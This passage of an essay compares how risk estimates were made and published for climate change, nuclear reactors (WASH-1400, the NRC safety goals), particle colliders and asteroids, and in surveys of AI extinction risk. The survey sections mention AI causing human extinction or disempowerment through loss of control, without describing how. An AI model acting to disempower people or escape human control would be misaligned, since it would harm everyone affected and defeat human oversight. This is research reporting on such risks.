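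Weitzman thought that climate change might be like this. Scientists have only limited evidence about how much the planet will warm, so the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the warming gets worse. Economists call this a fat tail. The harm from each further loss also grows quickly as people approach destitution. If the harm grows faster than its probability falls, the expected harm has no limit. Weitzman concluded that society should then be willing to give up almost everything now to protect itself, and he called this result the dismal theorem.

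An analyst can avoid the infinity by setting a maximum loss, but the answer will depend heavily on that maximum, which can't be estimated from data about ordinary years. Jones's papers set one implicitly. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, which is the most their extinction can cost if the analysis leaves out the future.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied that the theorem assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of disaster, as the journalist Ronald Bailey explained in a column carried by the German website Achgut. But governments have never spent everything they had on preventing asteroid impacts or pandemics, and if each of several dangers justified unlimited spending, the theorem could not help anyone choose between them. This is a good reason to reject infinite willingness to pay, but it does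 not establish what maximum loss an analyst should use.

After the exchange with Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details. The basic idea is that when both the odds and the size of the worst case are guesses, a precise expected loss mostly reflects where the analyst chose to cut off the range of outcomes. This remains true despite the criticism, and it applies at least as well to AI as to the climate.

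### A quiet reception

Jones presented his work on AI at the International Monetary Fund in January 2025, according to his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. That November the New York Times covered the second paper in *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?* (2025). An article in the Indian newspaper DT Next said one spending figure was 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified. Campaigners have also used his estimates. A forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand), cited them to argue for spending 1–8% of American GDP.

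Other economists have mostly built on the papers or cited them, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes such work for assuming that an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what the AI would gain from doing so.

There is no sign that any government had based a budget or a rule on these figures by late 2026, or that they had provoked a protest like those of 1995 and 2003. The lack of protest may be because no decision depended on them, whereas the IPCC's estimates were about to enter treaty negotiations. Jones also used a single value for everyone, so no group could complain that he had valued its members' lives less than other people's. His second paper may also have drawn less opposition because it argues for spending more on safety, which people who dislike putting prices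 on life usually want. His first paper looks more likely to cause anger, especially if an AI company cited it to defend a one-in-four chance of killing everyone in exchange for longer lives.

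## The 1975 reactor safety study and its withdrawn summary

Unlike Charles Jones, who made up the extinction risks in his first model, American nuclear officials spent three years and about $4 million calculating the odds of a reactor accident. They published the odds in October 1975 in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, after critics objected to how the summary presented those odds. But the NRC kept using the study's method, and in 1986 it set numerical goals for the risk a reactor may pose to people nearby.

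### How an event tree works

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. A 1957 study had estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely. Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the odds of a meltdown by counting past ones, because American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without any. The team had to calculate the odds from the failures of parts.

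An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Engineers multiply the chances along a path to find how likely it is. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) illustrates this with a large broken pipe in the cooling system. With invented figures, one path might look like this:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A large cooling pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 a year |
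| Emergency cooling fails | 1 in 100 |
| The system that removes radioactivity from the air fails | 1 in 100 |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 |

If these failures are independent, the chance of all four is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100 million a year. But in the study's example, all three safeguards need electricity. If the power fails 1 time in 500, the chance of both a pipe break and a power failure is 0.001 × 0.002, or 1 in 500,000 a year, and nothing else has to go wrong. An engineer who forgot that the safeguards share a power supply would understate the danger by a factor of about 200.

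The team mostly used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes, to find the chance that a safeguard fails. The safety systems need both alternating current, which supplies the energy, and direct current, which runs the controls. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so engineers multiply those two chances. They continue until they reach parts that have failure records, such as valves and pumps. Most of the records came from other industries, and the plausible failure rates for a part typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100.

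### Reactors and meteorites

The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that officials expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The summary compared the worst ones with other disasters:

| Event killing 1,000 or more people in the US | Chance per year |
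|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Explosion | 1 in 120 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures covered only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades. This adds up to several thousand deaths, so the comparison left out most of the people a severe accident would kill. According to a footnote, the charts showed only early deaths because nobody had comparable long-term figures for other disasters. That was a fair reason to leave out cancer deaths, but not to label the charts simply "fatalities". Reviewers had often asked for the label "early fatalities", but the team did not respond.

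The summary said that a broader segment of society should judge whether the risk was acceptable, but its comparisons encouraged readers to conclude that it was. According to the commission's short history, NRC's *reactor safety study*, some officials had wanted such comparisons to prove that reactors were safe. The NRC's press release repeated the comparisons and called the report "soundly based and impressive". Few people could check the analysis, which was nearly a foot thick and hard to follow. The public and policymakers read the summary instead, and they could easily see that comparing reactors with meteorites was meant to reassure them.

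### The critics and the Lewis review

Some of the first criticism came from inside the government. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff suggested that the draft better explain and justify its methods and results. The Environmental Protection Agency told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to control how its own staff used the study and to document public misuse quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' book *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof of safety. The group also criticized the study's treatment of quality control, the checks that a plant matches its design.

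A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had made that complaint hard to dismiss. Builders had broken the rules on separating cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and the only pump still supplying water was too small to supply enough for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

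Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly about the summary, and in July 1977 the commission appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the study's core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain the study understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and failures with a common cause.

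Common causes also limit what engineers can learn from experience. Lewis and colleagues consider an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. In 10,000 trials, each failure would happen about 100 times, often enough to measure, although the chance of seeing the whole accident even once would be only about 1%. But engineers can learn little about the danger from records of the separate failures if one fire can cause all three, as with the three valves in the factory hall.

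In its analysis of Browns Ferry, the study's team wrongly treated the failure of the last four relief valves as random, when the valves had run out of air from a shared tank. The team calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

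Some of the study's errors overstated the risk. It gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvising had saved Browns Ferry. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the nuclear industry's side of the argument, estimated that the study's average figures were most likely 12 times too high. The company had helped produce the original study and so had a reason to defend it, but it agreed that the stated uncertainty was too small by a factor of 13. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's reviewers, had a more basic objection. He doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

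### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement accepting the reviewers' findings (Hendrie 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the study's method.

The NRC continued to elicit estimates but restricted how it published and acted on them. It told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached. Staff who compared reactors with other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty. They could still use the odds to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

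News reports made the withdrawal sound more complete. Science News ran the headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), and the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, described the withdrawal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power.

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood the problem cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an American Nuclear Society article, the accident restored the study's credibility because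 the study had identified the weaknesses that led to it.

The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of dangers much more than its odds. The study put the odds of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies only about a 1.5% chance of a melt in the roughly 300 reactor-years that the largest American reactors had completed by 1978. A melt so soon suggests that the estimate was too low, although a single accident can't establish that. The study was more accurate about the consequences, where it had predicted that a core melt would most likely kill nobody soon afterwards, and nobody died soon after this one.

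### The 1986 safety goals

A presidential commission on the accident recommended that the NRC explain more clearly how safe reactors should be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years this took. The commission held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups in 1981, published a draft for comment in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. In August 1986 it adopted a policy with two numerical objectives:

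- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The 1975 study put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, which makes the first limit about 1 in 1.6 million a year. It estimated the risk to people living near reactors at 1 in 5 billion, about 3,000 times lower. People within a mile of a reactor would face a higher risk than that average, but a plant could still meet the limit even if the estimate were far too low.

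A limit on core melts would have been much harder to check. The drafts had said that the chance of a large melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, only twice the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. Rasmussen's team had said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, and the reviewers thought the uncertainty was even larger. The NRC left the core-melt limit out of its final policy. It said instead that it would seek reasonable assurance that no severe core damage would happen at an American plant, partly because such an accident could erode public confidence. A plant could meet the 0.1% rule and still have a meltdown that killed nobody, so the rule could not provide that assurance.

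The commission also dropped the price its drafts had set of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (one unit of radiation dose to one person), which was meant for deciding whether a safety improvement was worth the money. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety worried that such calculations would come to dominate decisions. In 1980 the committee had proposed giving extra weight to large disasters by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident would count as about 250. The final goals had no such weighting.

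A public limit on risk and a published estimate answer different objections. Better evidence can show that an estimate of an accident's likelihood is wrong, but evidence alone can't settle a limit, which, like the thresholds AI developers now set, is a decision about how much risk to allow. People can dispute a limit before anyone knows whether a plant meets it, as they did at the workshops. The 1975 summary blurred this difference by presenting estimates in a way that suggested the risk was acceptable. People can also hold the regulator to a limit, which they can't do with a reassuring estimate.

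### Why the NRC could keep using numbers

The law made it hard for the NRC to stop judging the risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" for the public, and Congress left regulators to decide what that means. They would have had to approve or reject plants even without probability estimates. The safety goals were not a regulation, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), but they influenced rules on when older plants must make improvements. The NRC, an accountable body, therefore used the numbers alongside engineering judgment and ordinary safety rules to make decisions it already had to make.

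The NRC also had data that improved as reactors operated. After 1979 its staff could estimate a subsystem's absolute chance of failure only with adequate data, and they had to either quantify the uncertainty or justify a cautious assumption. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog post *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 study screened 19,400 reports of incidents at American plants and found 169 that could have been early steps towards severe core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Engineers could use such near misses to check parts of their event trees without waiting for another meltdown.

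Outside review also became more thorough. In June 1989 the NRC set up a committee of American and foreign experts to examine NUREG-1150, the successor to Rasmussen's study. Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis group, led a review that called the new study "a good report", and the NRC staff published a response to each specific comment. Rasmussen's team had also invited comments and printed replies, but the Lewis group found that the team had sometimes evaded valid criticism.

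It is hard to say how much each of these changes mattered, because the NRC made them over the same years and under pressure after the Three Mile Island accident. The data were probably essential, because reviewers can check a calculation and insist on a wider range of uncertainty, but they can't supply failure records that don't exist.

The NRC now relies heavily on risk calculations in regulation, and some critics still object. In a report also called *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC has used incomplete and inaccurate estimates to justify smaller safety margins, and should stop using them until it corrects them. The 0.1% rule does not resolve that complaint, because the NRC needs the same estimates to tell whether a plant meets the rule.

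## Particle colliders and asteroids: one body that would not give odds and others that do

The NRC could check its estimates against thousands of reports of incidents at working reactors, but physicists had no such records when people asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. In 1999, before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, physicists published upper limits on the chance of such a disaster. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, later avoided giving odds for its own, larger collider. Astronomers routinely publish the odds that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and the public has mostly reacted calmly.

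### Black holes and strange matter

A collider smashes beams of protons or atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter suggesting that the collider at Brookhaven might make a small black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet", but called a disaster from one "not plausible". The London papers soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

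Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how one could be dangerous. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and perhaps become negative again. Once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would sink to the Earth's centre, where it might go on absorbing matter until the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. Brookhaven appointed four reviewers, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that for this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, survive in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge and form in these collisions, and that each of these was unlikely.

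Black holes became a more serious question in 2001, when theorists showed that CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might produce them if space has extra dimensions. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that radiation.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, natural particles that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than a collider provides. According to CERN's own safety report, cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon moves fast and would probably break up or escape, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave something nearly at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow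 strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and blow them up, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years.

### The Brookhaven limits and Adrian Kent's criticism

Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 500 million for each year that RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, ran, or below 1 in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That does not follow, because if the yearly chance were at their limit, the collider would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

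The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed this out and asked how small a limit on the risk would have to be. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Brookhaven's reviewers had offered several limits, the weakest of which, after revision, was 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths.

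In their first version, the reviewers had put the weakest limit at 1 in 10,000 and said that it left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses at how they went wrong. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the reviewers' assumptions cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but not a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. At those odds, cosmic rays would have made an average of about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping.

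The reviewers removed the phrase after Kent complained. They said they would not decide what limit was acceptable, and that they relied more on physical theory than on these limits. Kent thought this was a fair scientific response, but he was less happy that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, never sought new approval based on the revised case and still had the first version on its website in April 2003.

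Kent stresses that these figures are limits, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. He based his own standard on British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a disaster that would kill six billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. He was right that the published limits did not justify the reassurance people drew from them. His 1 in 10^15 standard is harder to defend, because it leaves out the benefits of research and probably no one could show that an experiment meets it.

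### Why CERN staff said "zero"

CERN took a different lesson from Brookhaven. In Elizabeth Kolbert's New Yorker article *Crash Course* (2007), CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said that Wilczek had been "perhaps a bit naïve" and that CERN officials were now instructed "not to say that the probability is very small" but to say that it is zero. To explain why, he put a pen on his desk. Under quantum mechanics, the pen has a tiny chance of falling through. This never happens, but the public might be alarmed if a physicist said the chance was "not identical to zero".

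The instruction is known only from Engelen's interview, but other evidence makes it credible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a recorded talk from August 2008 by John Ellis, a CERN theorist. A colleague congratulated Ellis on never having used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The colleague explained that any chance, multiplied by the loss of the Earth, could make the collider seem not worth the risk. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, but Ellis said he had obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate. The figure matches Dar and colleagues' ten-year limit for Brookhaven, so Rees may have been repeating it.

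CERN's formal safety review gave no odds of disaster either. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) said that any black holes "present no conceivable danger". They argued that black holes should evaporate. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm. Neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years or would already have stopped inside very dense stars, which have survived.

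Johnson, a law professor, observes that the wording grew stronger from one document to the next. The technical paper behind the review found no risk "of any significance", the review found no conceivable danger, and a CERN committee then called the review "proof". Four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. In 2010 Ellis called such reviews "a foregone conclusion" and said they had no scientific motivation, although he thought the community had a right to see the safety argument.

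CERN's worry was reasonable, since people do read an upper limit as if it were the odds. But the pen was a poor comparison. Critics of the LHC feared a particular mechanism, not the tiny chance that quantum mechanics gives to almost anything, and some physicists thought the first step of that mechanism, the making of black holes, was possible. Saying "zero" also hid a change in the safety case. In 1999 physicists had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might.

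### The lawsuits

Opponents went to court in at least three places. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the LHC's launch, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and the science writer Luis Sancho sued CERN and its American backers. A judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the case should fail, ruling in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury and that the United States does not control CERN.

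The German case came closest to the question of how much risk is acceptable. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to make CERN limit its collisions to energies that older colliders had already used. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, held that science must "practically exclude" a disaster of apocalyptic size before a state may support an experiment. But it also held that citizens must bear the uncertainty that lies beyond present knowledge, and that judges should not replace the government's assessment with their own. The woman lost because she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. The court set its standard without a number, and a probability would have been hard to use because judges would have needed a way to check it.

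### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small probability deserves suspicion even when experts calculate it honestly. An expert's figure is the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full chance also includes the cases in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

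In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is.

| The report's argument is | Chance | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

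The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second row. Even if the report's figure were zero, the total would still be one in a million, so the argument also applies to CERN's "zero."

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Dar and colleagues' calculation has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of at least one error. The Brookhaven argument was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if they had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run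 for five years, and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so the doubt raises it. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the reader should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

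The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous. Someone who thinks a collider has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth even if the safety argument fails will still put the overall risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues show convincingly that readers shouldn't take a tiny figure at face value, but they cannot supply a better one.

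They applied the same test to the LHC. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for putting it that low. They wanted further work before the LHC started, including independent calculations and a second team to look for flaws in the first team's case. They praised CERN's layered argument because a disaster would require every layer to fail. The layers help less if a single mistake about gravity could undermine several of them, as one fire could disable a reactor's separate safety systems.

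### The asteroid scare of 1998

Asteroid astronomers suffered a similar embarrassment a year before Brookhaven. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid discoveries, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass within 50,000 km of the Earth in 2028, and that a collision was unlikely but not out of the question. The story made front pages around the world. Within a day, astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990 and calculated that it would miss by almost a million kilometres. Colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said that even the original data showed essentially no chance of a collision.

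The astronomers responded by changing how they released odds. NASA asked the researchers it funded to check one another's calculations before going public, and the astronomical union offered an expert review within 72 hours. Waiting had a drawback, because Marsden's public announcement had prompted people to look for the old photographs, but a short delay for checking keeps most of the benefit of announcing.

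In 1999 a conference in Turin adopted the Torino scale, devised by the planetary scientist Richard Binzel. It rates asteroids in whole numbers from 0 to 10, based on their chance of impact and the energy an impact would release. Nearly all asteroids are at 0, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain. In 2005 astronomers softened the wording to avoid needless alarm but continued to publish the odds. Levels 2 to 4 now describe objects "meriting attention by astronomers" instead of "meriting concern".

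### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. A month later the odds passed 1%, which put it at level 3 on the Torino scale. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories set up on a United Nations recommendation, had fixed 1% years before as its threshold for sending a formal notice, and it sent one. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, while the European Space Agency's reached 2.8%. Six days later NASA's was 0.004% and the asteroid was back at level 0.

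The odds rose before they fell because of how astronomers calculate them. Suppose the first observations show only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, raising the chance to 3.2%. If the line then shortens again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. The European agency had explained at the start that the odds usually rise and then fall in this way.

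Newspapers called the asteroid a "city killer", and people online joked that they were hoping for a hit. Some people were alarmed as the estimated chance of impact rose. But there was no serious campaign to make the agencies stop publishing it, and after the all-clear the agencies did not claim that the chance had been zero all along.

### Why asteroid odds are easier to publish

NASA didn't create the asteroid, so when it gives a 3% chance of impact, people ask what it will do to protect them. If CERN had given a 1 in 50 million chance that its collider would cause a catastrophe, people could have asked what right it had to take that risk when it could have removed the danger by leaving the machine off. AI developers are in CERN's position when they estimate a danger that they create. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven tried to avoid this objection with what Kent calls the asteroid test,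 which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by a large asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural danger doesn't entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people.

Asteroid odds also answer the basis objection better than a collider's odds would. Astronomers know the laws of motion that govern an asteroid, and new observations usually show within weeks whether it will hit. NASA and the European agency calculate the odds separately, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Astronomers can also check some predictions against actual impacts, which nobody could do for a collider. In October 2008 they found a small asteroid, 2008 TC3, and correctly predicted that it would hit northern Sudan the next day.

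The size of the disaster explains less of the difference between colliders and asteroids. The asteroid 2024 YR4 threatened one city at most, but scientists also publish the odds of an impact that could end civilisation, and few people object.

The astronomers had agreed on the scale and the 1% threshold before they found 2024 YR4, so nobody could suspect them of choosing either to suit the result. Kent wanted something similar for colliders, and he also wanted reviewers who had no stake in the experiment. CERN could have done both without publishing odds, although outside reviewers would have been hard to find because about half the world's particle physicists use its machines.

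## Surveys and forecasting contests on AI extinction

CERN's physicists avoided giving odds of a disaster, but AI researchers have given theirs in surveys since 2016. Organisers have since put similar questions to the general public, to superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and, most recently, to AI systems. The answers run from below one in a thousand to above one in five. The range reflects both real disagreement and the wording of the questions.

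### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research group, emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them replied, about 21% of those it contacted. The median reply gave a 5% chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would prove "extremely bad" in the long run, for example by causing human extinction. In 2023 the group heard from 2,778 people, a response rate of about 15%, and worded the question differently for different respondents:

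| Chance that | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| They do so within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so the chance in the last row can't be higher than the chance in the first. Yet the last row's median was twice as high, probably because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

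### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the taboo trade-off experiments, helped to organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could earn money by persuading others. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

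In the XPT forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think this was the best exercise of its kind, point out that forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave close to zero. The lowest forecast for 2030 was exactly zero. A reader of the forum post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* called this a bad sign unless it came from rounding, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive.

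Months of argument changed few minds, so anyone who wants to use the results must decide which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would lean towards the superforecasters, because trained generalists have beaten specialists in earlier research. More recent evidence weakens that advice. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI solved one in September. Still, forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves could be right that it won't kill everyone.

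### The survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about smaller disasters in the near future. They used the Delphi method, in which participants anonymously give ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may then revise their own. The experts went through three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included academics, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies.

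Each expert assessed some of 24 risks, chosen to match their expertise, and divided their probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. If companies and governments continued their existing practices, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest means were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% if everyone took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

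Two public summaries changed the meaning of these figures. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. But Saeri and colleagues never asked the experts for an overall probability, and they warn that the risks probably overlap. With eighteen risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but only 10% if they were all the same event under different names.

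The other summary, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that "could kill millions". But a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also have counted. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on money because it was easier to quantify, so their 21% does not estimate the chance of a million deaths.

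### The newest panel and the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

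| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | No scenario stated | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

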